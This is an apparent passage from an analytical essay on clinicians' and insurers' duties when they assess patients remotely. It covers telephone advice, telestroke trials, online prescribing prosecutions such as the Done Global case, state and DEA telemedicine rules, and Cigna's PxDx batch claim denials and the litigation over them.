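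Responsibility shifts somewhat if the person at the bedside is not a doctor. LSU Law Center's *The Telemedicine Physician–Patient Relationship*, an older guide, expected courts to leave primary responsibility with a local physician. If the local clinician was not a physician, it expected courts to hold the remote doctor responsible for all of the patient's care, unless another physician was supervising. Simon fits neither description well, because she was authorized to diagnose and treat Warren herself but not to admit her.

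A treating clinician can usually follow telephone advice if the adviser has the relevant expertise, has heard the important findings and has accounted for them in the answer. Juries allow some room for reliance. Smith, the doctor who admitted Ashley Irvin, could not remember looking at the X-ray films that came with her, and he conceded that they would have shown him the shunt needed repair. He had understood that a radiologist in her home town had read them as negative, but no doctor there had looked at them. The jury cleared him, which seems generous, since the films were available to him and the shunt was already under suspicion.

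When the advice conflicts with the bedside findings, the clinician should put the conflict to the adviser directly. If the answer does not resolve it, the clinician should order the missing test, ask the adviser to come, or send the patient to somebody who can examine them and act. Bonds did part of this when she went back to check Kevin's neck. Before leaving the hospital, she asked a nurse to write an order for Fulbright to see Kevin early in the morning, but the message never reached Fulbright, and by the time she found out, he was in a long operation. Kevin could not move his limbs and a surgeon had offered to come, so a second telephone call would have been safer than a note in the chart.

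Simon also noticed a conflict, since she thought that Warren had an infection and had never heard that diabetes could raise the white cell count. But when she asked Baldwin about the count, she asked whether diabetes could be responsible, and a yes did not settle whether Warren also had an infection. Simon later testified that "I had two physicians that changed my mind", though neither had ruled infection out. She could have sent Warren to Fairview's emergency room, as Baldwin had once done with one of her own patients. Simon had thought of taking a chest X-ray but did not tell Dinter, and she never considered an antibiotic.

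### How much a telephone report leaves out

Stroke care allows an unusually direct measurement of remote advice, because specialists often advise distant hospitals on whether to give a clot-dissolving drug. The drug works only if given within hours and can cause bleeding in the brain, so wrongly giving or withholding it can do serious harm.

The STRokE DOC trial, which Meyer and colleagues published in *Lancet Neurology* in 2008, randomly assigned 222 patients at four remote hospitals to a telephone or video consultation. In the telephone consultations, the specialist talked to the local doctor. In the video consultations, the specialist examined the patient over a two-way link and looked at the brain scan. Reviewers judged the decision about the drug to be correct in 98% of the video cases and 82% of the telephone cases.

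That is a large gap, about one extra wrong decision for every six telephone calls. The video group's specialists also saw the scan themselves, so the gap does not come purely from seeing the patient. Deaths and patients' abilities after 90 days did not differ significantly between the groups, although the video group had more severe strokes to begin with and the trial was small for detecting such differences. The two groups received the drug at similar rates, so the advantage of video was mainly in choosing the right patients.

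*Stroke Telemedicine for Arizona Rural Residents, the Legacy Telestroke Study* credits the STRokE DOC trials in California and Arizona with first showing that remote stroke care works, and describes the network that followed, in which specialists in Phoenix advised seven hospitals. Video has not replaced the telephone everywhere. A worldwide survey, *Telemedicine networks for acute stroke*, found that 21% of networks consult without a video examination, while 93% transfer brain images. A specialist on the telephone today has therefore often seen the scan, and may be less hampered by the lack of video than the telephone group was in the trial.

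Newer results mostly favour video, but they are weaker evidence. *The Role of Videoconferencing Teleconsultation in Improving Transfer Efficiency and Functional Outcomes* retrospectively compared 41 rural patients who had a video consultation with 42 who went through the standard referral process. In the video group, 63% received clot-dissolving treatment and 34% had a procedure to remove the clot, compared with 41% and 14% in the standard group. Doctors also began the clot-removal procedure about 35 minutes sooner after arrival in the video group. Five patients died in the video group and seven in the standard group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The patients were not randomly assigned, and a higher treatment rate does not by itself show that the right people were treated.

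Ambulance crews face the same choice with less equipment. In *Video consultation in the prehospital stroke chain of care*, researchers gave 12 ambulances a video link to neurologists for 13 months. Of 44 eligible patients, only five had a completed video consultation, partly because there was not enough equipment.

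## Prescribing online, and the duty to arrange an examination

In the telephone cases, someone with clinical training had usually seen the patient, but a doctor who prescribes through a website may have only the information the patient typed, and in one California case the patients did not exist.

### Richard Holmes and the fictitious patients

Richard Holmes prescribed through Kwikmed, an online portal. An investigator for the Medical Board of California invented two patients. She requested Viagra while posing as a man, and she requested the emergency contraceptive Ella, saying a friend might be pregnant. Holmes issued both prescriptions. Paterick (2023) reports in *Telemedicine* that the board suspended his licence.

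Paterick's summary comes from the board's First Amended Accusation, which sets out charges and not findings. The board alleged that the standard of care for prescribing any drug requires an appropriate physical examination. Before prescribing Viagra, it said, a doctor must do all of the following:

| Assessment | What it could reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Detailed history, including a psychological history | The cause of the problem, including psychiatric illness |
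| Genital examination | Anatomical defects or undiagnosed low testosterone |
| Vital signs | High blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat |
| Heart and lung examination | Valve disease or lung disease |
| Neurological examination | Nerve damage from alcohol or diabetes |

The full list is hard to defend as a minimum. Pharmacists in Britain have sold Viagra without a prescription since 2018, after asking the customer some questions but without a genital examination. But erectile trouble can be an early sign of diabetes or heart disease, and a man who gets his tablets by filling in a questionnaire may not learn about either for years.

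The board also charged Holmes with failing to confirm who the patient was, a charge that seems stronger. Viagra can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure in men who take nitrates for angina. The board said that some men seek the drug online after their own physicians have refused it because of life-threatening contraindications (reasons why a patient should not have a treatment). A questionnaire can ask about nitrates, but a man who has already been refused knows which answer will get him the drug. Checking his identity and medical records might expose the lie, which a physical examination would not.

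California allowed doctors to prescribe from questionnaires, as Paterick points out, but the board still did not think Holmes had met the standard of care. A method can be legal and still not be good enough for a particular drug and patient. Both patients were fictitious, so no one was harmed, but the board did not need an injury to reach its conclusion.

American regulators had been pursuing online prescribers for years. In 2002, Illinois ordered the Indiana company MyDoc.com to stop treating Illinois patients. Reed, in a law review article, took the order to mean that doctors there could not prescribe without a physical examination or an existing relationship with the patient. The California medical board brought a case against a physician named Opsahl, who had interviewed his patients by telephone. California Healthline's *California Physician May Lose Medical License over Allegations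 of Illegal Prescriptions* reported that the board interpreted state law's "good faith examination" to mean an examination in person. The board then fined six out-of-state doctors more than $48 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003). The law allowed fines of up to $25,000 per prescription, so the total covered at least 1,900 prescriptions.

The current statute, California Code's *Section 2242.1* (2023), still prohibits internet prescribing without "an appropriate prior examination and medical indication", with the same maximum fine. The word "appropriate" leaves the board to decide what examination each drug requires. KGTV's *Coronado-based doctor on probation for prescribing hormones to patients for weight loss* reports that the board found Roozbeh Badii grossly negligent toward three women he treated through a website and put him on probation for five years.

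### When poor assessment becomes a crime

A careless prescription is normally a matter for a civil court or a licensing body. Improperly prescribing controlled drugs, such as opioids and stimulants, can also be a crime, but carelessness alone is not enough to convict a doctor. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorized or intended it to be.

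A physician named Malikian crossed that line. mHealthIntelligence reports that in 2020 he prescribed 702 oxycodone pills to an undercover officer over four months without properly evaluating the officer or verifying the officer's identity. He prescribed another opioid and Xanax to a second officer. Investigators had used a similar method on Holmes, but the drugs Malikian prescribed were far more dangerous. Many of his prescriptions also included instructions to pharmacies not to verify them because the patient needed the drug urgently, which is hard to explain as a mistake. He lost his licence and pleaded guilty in 2023.

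Done Global did this on a much larger scale. The California company sold monthly subscriptions to people seeking treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and its clinicians prescribed Adderall and other stimulants. On 18 November 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted its founder and chief executive, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled substances, distributing them (four counts) and conspiring to commit health care fraud, according to the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of Digital Health Company convicted* (2025). The jury also convicted Ruthia He of conspiring to obstruct justice. Federal authorities called the case their first prosecution of a telehealth company for illegal drug distribution, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Founder of telehealth startup Done convicted in Adderall fraud scheme*.

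*Digital Health Company Founder/CEO & Clinical President Sentenced in $100M Adderall Distribution* (2026), from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), gives the government's account of the trial evidence about Done, the digital health company. Done capped first appointments at half the usual length and pressed clinicians to prescribe stimulants to patients they did not believe had ADHD. After the first diagnosis, the platform generated a message that the patient wanted a refill, and a prescriber signed. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Refills continued while patients were in involuntary psychiatric care, and even after some had died. Three mothers testified that they had tried to warn the company to stop prescribing to their children.

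Brody himself prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 members, about 60 each. He never evaluated any of them or opened a record, and he said a refill took him 30 seconds. His signature was a nominal sign-off, meaning approval without considering the individual case.

Brody and the founder knew that the assessments were inadequate. Clinical leaders had repeatedly warned them of "legal consequences". The founder told worried staff that she would buy a luxury car for the first person to get arrested. Brody told one prescriber to prescribe stimulants to patients regardless and not worry about going to jail. The company also falsely told insurers that it used urine drug screens and had tried other drugs first. An overworked doctor who signed a refill too quickly would be in a very different position from Brody and the founder, even if the patient suffered the same harm.

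On 7 July 2026 the court sentenced the founder to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined them $1 million each. Prosecutors have also indicted Done Global and a medical practice. The Department of Justice alleges that the company arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million pills and took in over $100 million.

Done's patients had a first appointment, so a rule that required only an initial examination would not have stopped the refills. A doctor can often reasonably renew a prescription without seeing the patient again, but only after checking that nothing important has changed, and nobody at Done checked.

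### Maryland's rules

Maryland law is unusually detailed about what a remote prescriber must do. Under Maryland Code, *Health Occupations § 1-1003*, a practitioner must carry out a clinical evaluation appropriate to the patient and the condition before treating or prescribing by telehealth. When in-person care is clinically appropriate, the practitioner must provide it or refer the patient for it. The practitioner must also meet the same standard of care as in a clinic.

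The statute permits an asynchronous evaluation, in which the patient sends information and the practitioner considers it later. Code of Maryland Regulations' *Patient Evaluation*, which governs physicians, is stricter and requires a live audiovisual evaluation "adequate to establish diagnoses and identify underlying conditions or contraindications". It exempts asynchronous services only if the patient has already had such an evaluation, by video or in person. A dermatologist who has examined someone's eczema can therefore renew a prescription for cream from photographs, but cannot write the first prescription from photographs alone.

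The state's rule for podiatrists, also titled *Patient Evaluation*, has a looser exception. It exempts asynchronous services from its evaluation and referral requirements without requiring an earlier visit. However, podiatrists still have separate evaluation and referral duties under the statute, and the rule forbids them from treating or prescribing solely on the basis of an online questionnaire.

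The physicians' equivalent, the Code of Maryland Regulations' *Standard Related to Telehealth*, bans prescribing "based solely on a static online questionnaire". This clearly covers a fixed form, but it may not cover an interview that chooses each question based on the last answer. That leaves some uncertainty about automated interviews and arrangements like Utah's trials of prescribing by AI.

The difference between the statute and the physicians' regulation may not last. In 2021 the Maryland Board of Physicians said in its *FAQs For Telehealth* that doctors could use asynchronous telehealth, and warned that its regulations did not yet reflect changes in the law. The Maryland Department of Health's *Notice of Proposed Action* later proposed amending the regulation on standards. In the meantime, the safe course for a physician is to see a new patient by live video, which satisfies both the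 statute and the regulation.

The board also says in its guidance that practitioners should see a patient in person if the standard of care calls for information they can get only that way. A doctor cannot excuse a missing test by saying the technology made it impossible.

### Questionnaires in Britain and Australia

The Medical Board of Australia takes a firmer position on questionnaires. Its telehealth guidelines, in force since September 2023, say that prescribing without a real-time consultation is not good practice and that the board does not support it. They specifically include prescribing from a health questionnaire when the doctor has never spoken to the patient. This is not quite a ban, because a doctor who does it may still try to explain why it was appropriate and necessary in the circumstances.

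Britain's General Medical Council leaves more to the doctor's judgment. Its 2021 prescribing guidance does not rule out questionnaires, but the doctor must decide whether the form of consultation suits the patient's needs, including any need for a physical examination, and must be able to have a dialogue with the patient. The council allows doctors to prescribe injectable cosmetic drugs such as Botox only after a physical examination.

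The General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates British pharmacies, tightened its guidance in February 2025. For weight-loss drugs, online prescribers can no longer rely on a questionnaire alone and must independently verify the person's height, weight or body mass index. The California board had accused Holmes of omitting much the same check.

A doctor could comply with one of these rules and break another. A telephone call satisfies the Australian board but not Maryland's regulation, which requires the doctor to see the patient on a screen. A doctor can learn much more from a call than from a form alone, by asking about an odd answer or hearing that the patient is breathless or confused. A call might also have exposed an investigator who was posing as a man. But neither a call nor a video link measures blood pressure, so an assessment can include a live conversation and still be inadequate.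 Australia's approach is easier to enforce, because a regulator can find out whether a conversation took place. The British approach is better suited to a patient who wants a repeat of a mild skin cream and has nothing to discuss.

### American rules on controlled drugs in December 2026

Under the Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act of 2008, an American practitioner must generally evaluate a patient in person before prescribing a controlled drug online. Federal agencies relaxed this requirement in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They have since extended the relaxation four times, most recently to 31 December 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *DEA Finalizes Special Registration For Telemedicine* (2026). In December 2026, practitioners registered with the DEA can still prescribe drugs in Schedules II to V, including Adderall and oxycodone, by telemedicine to patients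 they have never met.

DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) is a permanent rule that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates two registrations for practitioners who have not examined the patient in person. One covers drugs in Schedules III to V. The other adds Schedule II and is open only to certain specialists. Psychiatric Times' *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* lists the eligible specialties as psychiatry, hospice care, palliative care, long-term care, paediatrics, neurology and oncology. Practitioners also need a separate $55 registration for each state where they have patients.

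Any practitioner registered with the DEA can continue prescribing by live video until 15 August 2027. Foley & Lardner's *DEA Special Registration For Telemedicine Rule* (2026) explains that those who apply by that date can continue while they wait for a decision. They must verify patients' identities, check the state databases that record controlled-drug prescriptions, and use live video except when treating opioid addiction. Anyone who applies later must stop until they receive the registration.

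The DEA dropped several of its earlier proposals, including a cap on the share of a practitioner's Schedule II prescriptions that could come from telemedicine and a separate registration for online platforms. Dropping the platform registration seems a real loss, because executives at Done set the length of appointments, the pay and the refill system, and a rule aimed at individual clinicians does not directly govern those decisions. Criminal law does cover them, but it is applied only after years of prescribing.

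### How accurate and safe remote consultations are

Mayo Clinic researchers compared video and in-person diagnoses for 2,393 patients (*JAMA Network Open*, 2022). Each patient had a video consultation about a new problem between March and June 2020 and then saw a clinician in person about the same problem within 90 days. The two diagnoses matched for 2,080 patients, or 86.9%.

Agreement varied widely around the average. It was 96.8% for tumours but 64.7% for diseases of the ear, which is unsurprising because an ordinary webcam cannot show the eardrum. By specialty, it ranged from 77.3% in ear, nose and throat medicine to 96.0% in psychiatry. The psychiatric figure suggests that the video format was not the problem at Done. Psychiatrists diagnose mainly by talking to the patient, and Done's prescribers hurried or skipped that conversation.

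The error rate of video diagnosis could be higher or lower than the other 13%. The researchers treated the in-person diagnosis as correct, but the second clinician had the advantage of seeing the illness later, and even two clinicians who both examine a patient sometimes disagree. The study also left out patients who did not come in afterwards. Many of them probably got better, which would make video look worse in the study than it is. Others may have had a wrong diagnosis that nobody discovered. The consultations took place by video at a well-equipped clinic, so the results offer little reassurance about prescribing from a form.

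Payne and colleagues (*BMJ Quality and Safety*, 2024) analysed 95 safety incidents from remote encounters in UK primary care, drawn from complaints, settled negligence claims and incident reports. They combined these with a study that followed 12 general practices for about two years to see how staff kept patients safe on ordinary days. In the incidents, clinicians had chosen the wrong type of consultation, gathered too little information or made too limited an assessment. They then diagnosed some patients late or wrongly, or underestimated how urgent the problem was, and a few patients died.

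The researchers concluded that deaths and serious harm were extremely rare, but their 95 incidents cannot provide a rate because they came from files of things that had gone wrong, not from all consultations. The study is more useful for showing which patients seemed especially vulnerable. These included patients with cardiac or abdominal emergencies, vague symptoms, complicated existing illnesses or difficulty communicating, and those whose earlier treatment had not worked. Philipa Hodgson, whose pain had persisted despite antibiotics, was one such patient.

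In the day-to-day work of the 12 practices, safety often depended on individual staff taking the initiative, for example by speaking up or finding a different arrangement for a particular patient. This safeguard is fragile in a busy practice, and a service that pays its staff per prescription gives them little reason to take that initiative.

### The duty to arrange an examination

When remote information is not enough to decide safely, the professional has to see the patient or have someone else do so. Suppose a man of 60 uses a website to order more indigestion tablets and mentions that the pain now comes on when he climbs stairs. The pain could be indigestion or angina, which occurs when the heart does not get enough blood.

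The doctor first has to notice that the form cannot settle this, which is easy to miss because the man asked for indigestion tablets and every answer can be read as indigestion. The Maryland board's test helps because it focuses on what a competent doctor would need to know rather than how confident this doctor feels. A competent doctor would want a heart tracing (an ECG), which the website cannot provide. Under the p × s × L test, the new symptom has raised p, and s was already high.

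The doctor should then tell the man plainly that the pain might be coming from his heart and that nobody can rule this out online. If the website rejects his order without explanation, he may conclude that it has run out of stock and try another. If it sends the tablets with a general warning to see a doctor about persistent symptoms, he may reasonably assume that somebody has already considered whether his heart is the cause.

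The patient also needs somewhere to be examined. If he has a family doctor who can do an ECG, the website's doctor can, with his consent, send a letter there. If he has none, telling him to "see your doctor" won't get him examined, and the website's doctor should find a clinic or an emergency department that will take him. The casualty officer who sent Mr Barnett home did tell him to see his own doctor, but that was far too slow for a man already vomiting at a hospital.

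How quickly he should go depends on details that the form may not have asked for. An appointment within days may be enough if the pain comes only on the stairs and has been the same for weeks, but he needs an ambulance if it has started to come on at rest. Paterick holds the physician responsible for judging the urgency and explaining it. A remote doctor also has to know where the patient is, because an email address is not enough to send an ambulance. The Maryland Board of Physicians expects practitioners to establish the patient's location, have a second way of making contact if the technology fails, and have a procedure for emergencies.

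Somebody must then check that the examination happened. In the hospital cases, Janet Horn asked a junior colleague to see Patrick Bolitho, but the junior never got the message because of a flat battery. Philipa Hodgson attended the appointment her GP had booked, but the second GP did not examine her pelvis. Calling the man with chest pain the next day to ask whether he has had the ECG, and what it showed, would catch both kinds of failure. No service can chase every patient with a mild rash, so the effort should depend on how dangerous a missed appointment would be.

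Finally, the doctor should record what the man reported, why it was not enough, what advice he received, how urgent it was and how he replied. The next clinician can use the note, and a court will trust it more than a later reconstruction like the one in Hodgson's case.

### Patients who refuse or live far away

A competent adult may refuse an examination, but the doctor must make sure the patient knows the risks of refusing. The Supreme Court of California dealt with this in *Truman v. Thomas* (1980). Rena Truman's family doctor had offered her a cervical smear test more than once. She said she could not afford it, and declined even when he offered to let her pay later. He did not tell her that cervical cancer could kill her if nobody found it early. She died of it at 30. The jury cleared the doctor, but the court ordered a new trial, holding that a doctor must explain the material risks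 of refusing a test as well as those of accepting one.

The doctor should therefore tell the man with chest pain that he could have a heart attack, not only that the website recommends a check-up. The doctor should also ask why he is refusing. A patient who cannot leave work may accept an evening appointment, and one worried about the bill may accept a cheaper clinic.

If a doctor cannot prescribe a drug safely without an examination, a patient who refuses one is not entitled to the drug. But stopping a drug can also be dangerous. Someone with epilepsy who has run out of tablets may have a seizure, so it could be better to supply a week's worth and book an appointment within the week. The short supply limits both the risk of a seizure and the risk of prescribing without an examination, but renewing it every week would be hard to defend.

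Patients who live far away need an examination as much as anyone else, but someone other than the prescriber can do it. The physicians' rule in the Code of Maryland Regulations allows a practitioner to use a surrogate examiner, or an evaluation by another licensed practitioner who is providing cover. The school nurse in Kaspar's example did something similar by letting a distant doctor see inside a child's ear. For other patients, a reading from a pharmacy's blood pressure machine or a blood test at a local laboratory would provide the missing information. The remote doctor should tell the examiner exactly what to look for, since a local nurse who is told only to examine the patient may check the wrong thing.

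When nobody nearby can examine the patient, the doctor has to compare the risk of treating on incomplete information with the risk of leaving the patient untreated, explain both, and let the patient choose if both options are reasonable.

### Whether examination rules deny care

Critics of examination rules argue that the alternative to a remote prescription is often no treatment. When the DEA proposed in 2023 to bring back in-person requirements for many controlled drugs, it received a record 38,000 comments. Mondaq's *DEA Appears Close To Finalizing Telemedicine Special Registration* reports that many warned of harm to patients who already struggled to reach a doctor. Telehealth lobbyists cited by Vaidya (2026) in *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances* say parts of the final rule could still restrict access to drugs.

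The critics are right that a fair comparison includes the people who go without a drug because they cannot get an examination, so whether requiring one does more good than harm can depend on the drug. Suppose 1,000 people want a drug, and a rule sends all of them for an in-person examination. The examinations find a dangerous problem in five, but another 50 people cannot get to an appointment and go without the drug. If the drug would have prevented serious harm in one in five of those 50, the rule harms ten people to protect five. If it would have prevented serious harm in only one in 500, the rule harms almost nobody and is clearly worthwhile.

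This reasoning supports the DEA's exception for opioid addiction. Untreated addiction often kills, and patients without a reliable video connection may be among those least able to travel. An exception for Viagra is much harder to justify, because going without it is seldom dangerous. Some of the men who order it online should not take it, and the rule is meant to keep them from getting it.

Nobody can estimate these numbers with much confidence. Thousands of comments show that people are worried, though some commenters stood to lose patients or revenue, and the comments don't show how many patients would go without treatment. How many give up also depends on the rule. Requiring patients to travel to the prescriber's own office would exclude many more of them than accepting an examination at any local clinic, and a local examination would catch most of the same problems.

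The access argument also doesn't justify Done's practices or those of a doctor who never reads the answers. Done's patients could reach a clinician by video from home, and the company limited their time with that clinician. Spending a few more minutes with each patient, checking the record before each refill and replying to the worried mothers would not have required anyone to travel. Regulators can require that much almost everywhere. They should be more cautious about requiring an in-person examination, and do so only when remote assessment misses a lot about the condition and patients can realistically get to an appointment.

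## Insurance denials signed without opening the file

Brody, the clinical president of Done, said a refill took him 30 seconds. Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused, according to internal documents that the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described in March 2023.

An insurer's doctor does not treat patients and rarely needs to meet them. In a billing dispute, direct examination usually means reading the medical file. Former Cigna employees said the company's doctors did not open the files.

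### How PxDx works

A doctor who bills an insurer sends one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna's system, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), processes the two codes in three steps:

1. Software compares the procedure code with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for that procedure. If the diagnosis is on the list, Cigna pays automatically.
2. If the diagnosis is not on the list, the software sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Such claims arrive in batches.
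3. The director signs the refusals electronically. The patient receives a letter with the director's name on it, explaining that the treatment was not medically necessary.

Cigna and its former employees disagree about what the director does before signing. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Two others said the claims reached them without even the patient's race or sex.

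Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these letters. He had persistent bone pain, and his own doctor ordered a blood test that confirmed a suspected vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. He then took the case to an outside reviewer, who read his record and, seven months after the test, found it justified. Cigna eventually paid.

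Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said Cigna wanted it because the company had found that paying for a cheap test cost less than reviewing the claim. Ordinarily, a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reviews it, which can cost a few hundred dollars per refusal.

Cigna had not been reading these files before PxDx either. By the p × s × L > C test, spending a few hundred dollars to check a $350 bill is rarely worthwhile. But the test does not determine whether an insurer should pay or refuse the claims it leaves unread. When Cigna switched from paying them all to refusing some unread, it shifted the cost of mistakes from itself to patients and their doctors. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, which it expected would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna added the test despite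 warning of "a negative customer experience" in its own presentation.

### A hundred hours of physician time

The documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022. At the reported average, the total time was

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

One doctor working full time could do that in two and a half weeks. If the directors had opened every file and spent five minutes on each, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Muney was right that individual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

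An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is compatible with a few careful reviews, but not with a proper look at most claims. The doctor who clicked and submitted said that 50 refusals took 10 seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. If directors handled 99% of claims at that speed and spent 100 seconds on each of the rest, the average would still be about 1.2 seconds.

Cheryl Dopke, who signed van Terheyden's letter, refused about 60,000 claims in one month. If she had worked 40 hours a week on nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds for each claim.

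### Cigna's answer

Cigna told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, and called the reporting "biased and incomplete". Cigna later published a longer reply, which makes these points:

- PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. For vitamin D alone, Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes.
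- The review takes place after the treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it.
- Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and the refusals are less than 1% of all its claims.
- A doctor can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code, or appeal. Medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match and will discuss them with the treating doctor.
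- Doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a refused service, so most patients pay nothing extra.
- Medicare uses a similar process, as do other insurers.
- The savings go to the employers and other clients who pay for the plans, and directors have no incentive to refuse claims.
- The software sorts codes and involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning.

Several of these points are reasonable. A refused bill is much less dangerous than a missed heart attack, and PxDx pays most claims faster than a person would. The 94% figure is also consistent with ProPublica's count, since 300,000 refusals would be 6% of five million claims. But the figure does not show that anyone considered the other 6%.

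The right of appeal offers limited protection because few patients use it. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. Suppose one in ten of 300,000 refusals was wrong, and patients with a good case appealed no more often than the others. Patients would then have left 28,500 of the 30,000 wrong refusals unappealed. Some doctors would have corrected the code and been paid, but Cigna has not published how many. PBS reported a similar pattern across American insurers, which issued more than 49 million denials in 2021. Customers appealed about 0.2% of them.

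Nobody knows how many PxDx refusals were wrong. According to ProPublica, the chair of a congressional committee that asked Cigna for documents pointed out that members of its Medicare Advantage plans appealed about a fifth of refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the government pays to cover older and disabled people. The 80% figure is a poor guide to PxDx because it concerns a different kind of refusal and people tend to appeal when they have a strong case.

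A rule that looks up a code in a list and pays or refuses a claim accordingly is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, though a very simple one, so Cigna's denial that PxDx is an algorithm is hard to accept. The simplicity does support Cigna's best argument, which is that doctors made the medical decision when they wrote the list, and that applying the list to a claim needs no further judgment.

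That works when the list anticipated the patient's circumstances. Van Terheyden's doctor had a reason for the test that was apparently not in the code, but a person who read the file could have seen it. The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that state law required medical directors to be objective and flexible in each case, and that they would have difficulty complying if they were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software".

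### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) accused Cigna of letting its doctors sign off on denials in batches, even though its policies stated that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that PxDx only identified claims that the plans did not cover.

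Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on the case on 31 March 2025 in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Two of the claims arise under ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans. ERISA makes whoever administers a plan a fiduciary, with a duty to follow the plan's terms.

| Claim | Continued for | Dismissed for | Reason for dismissal |
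| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaid benefits (ERISA) | Nobody | All six patients | They had not identified plan terms that covered their treatment. Rentsch had also sued too late. |
| Breach of fiduciary duty (ERISA) | Dababneh, Rentsch, Abbas | Kisting-Leung, Thornhill, Bredlow | PxDx had not handled their claims. |
| Unfair competition (California) | Dababneh, Abbas | Kisting-Leung, Thornhill, Bredlow, Rentsch | PxDx had not handled the first three patients' claims, and Rentsch had sued too late. |

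The case is named after Kisting-Leung, although PxDx had not refused her claim. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter to the patient and the doctor, and that no such letter existed for her, Thornhill or Bredlow. The patients offered no evidence against this. Drozd allowed all six to amend their complaint.

Under the plans, a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, because the patients themselves alleged in their complaint that doctors used PxDx to refuse claims. Drozd assumed, without deciding, that the standard most lenient to Cigna applied, under which an administrator's reading of a plan fails only if it conflicts with the plan's plain language. He held that Cigna's reading failed even under that standard, because it would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director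 pushes the button".

A medical director has to consider whether a test was necessary in order to determine that it was or wasn't. According to the patients, the software had determined this before the director saw the batch, and nothing the director did could have changed the result, so the signature was only nominal. It would have been just as nominal if a clerk had sorted the claims by hand, so it makes little difference whether PxDx counts as an algorithm.

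The state claim rested on a California statute that allows only a licensed physician, or another competent licensed health professional, to refuse care for lack of medical necessity. Drozd thought the patients had adequately alleged that PxDx was making the refusals. He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

Cigna also argued that ERISA overrides the state statute. ERISA displaces many state laws about employee benefits but does not displace those that regulate insurance. Drozd held that the statute regulates insurance because it stops Californians from buying cheaper insurance in which someone or something other than a licensed professional decides what is medically necessary.

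Drozd was ruling on a motion to dismiss, a stage at which a judge takes the complaint's factual allegations as true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. He did not find that Cigna's doctors had signed without looking, or that they took 1.2 seconds, a figure that came from the news report. He did look at evidence on whose claims had gone through PxDx, because that affected who was entitled to sue. The ruling is good authority for reading "by a medical director" to require an actual decision, but it is not evidence of what happened inside Cigna.

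In its formal answer, filed that May, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary, but again denied that PxDx was an algorithm. It also denied sending Rentsch a letter in 2016 about a spinal injection. Yet Drozd had dismissed Rentsch's state claim partly on the ground that a letter from that year had told him about PxDx.

The case has not yet gone to trial. By August 2026, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch were the only remaining named plaintiffs, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* by the two sides' lawyers (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026). The stipulation asked for a timetable running into 2027, with the trial still set for 30 November that year. The case shares witnesses with a parallel class action in Connecticut, *Snyder et al v. Cigna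 Group et al* (Law360, 2023).

On 30 October 2026, Cigna members asked a California federal court to approve a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The court and date are consistent with this case's timetable. A class action generally needs a question the court can answer for everyone at once. If the directors considered each claim, Cigna can argue that the court must examine each one separately. If they signed in batches, the speed that made PxDx cheap may also make it easier to challenge, because the patients can point to a single practice that affected all of them.

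### File review in disability insurance

American courts let insurers decide claims without examining anyone. In disability insurance, an insurer often pays a doctor to do a file review. The reviewer reads the treating doctors' notes, scans and test results and gives an opinion, from those records alone, on whether the person can work. This reviewer has at least looked at the file, which the Cigna directors allegedly failed to do.

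In *Black & Decker Disability Plan v. Nord* (2003), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that ERISA does not require a disability plan to give special weight to a patient's treating doctors, or to meet an extra burden of explanation when it disagrees with them. But a plan may not arbitrarily refuse to credit reliable evidence, including a treating doctor's opinion. Kenneth Nord had a degenerative disease of the spine and a desk job. His own doctors thought he could not work, while a neurologist who examined him for the plan thought he could, with pain medication.

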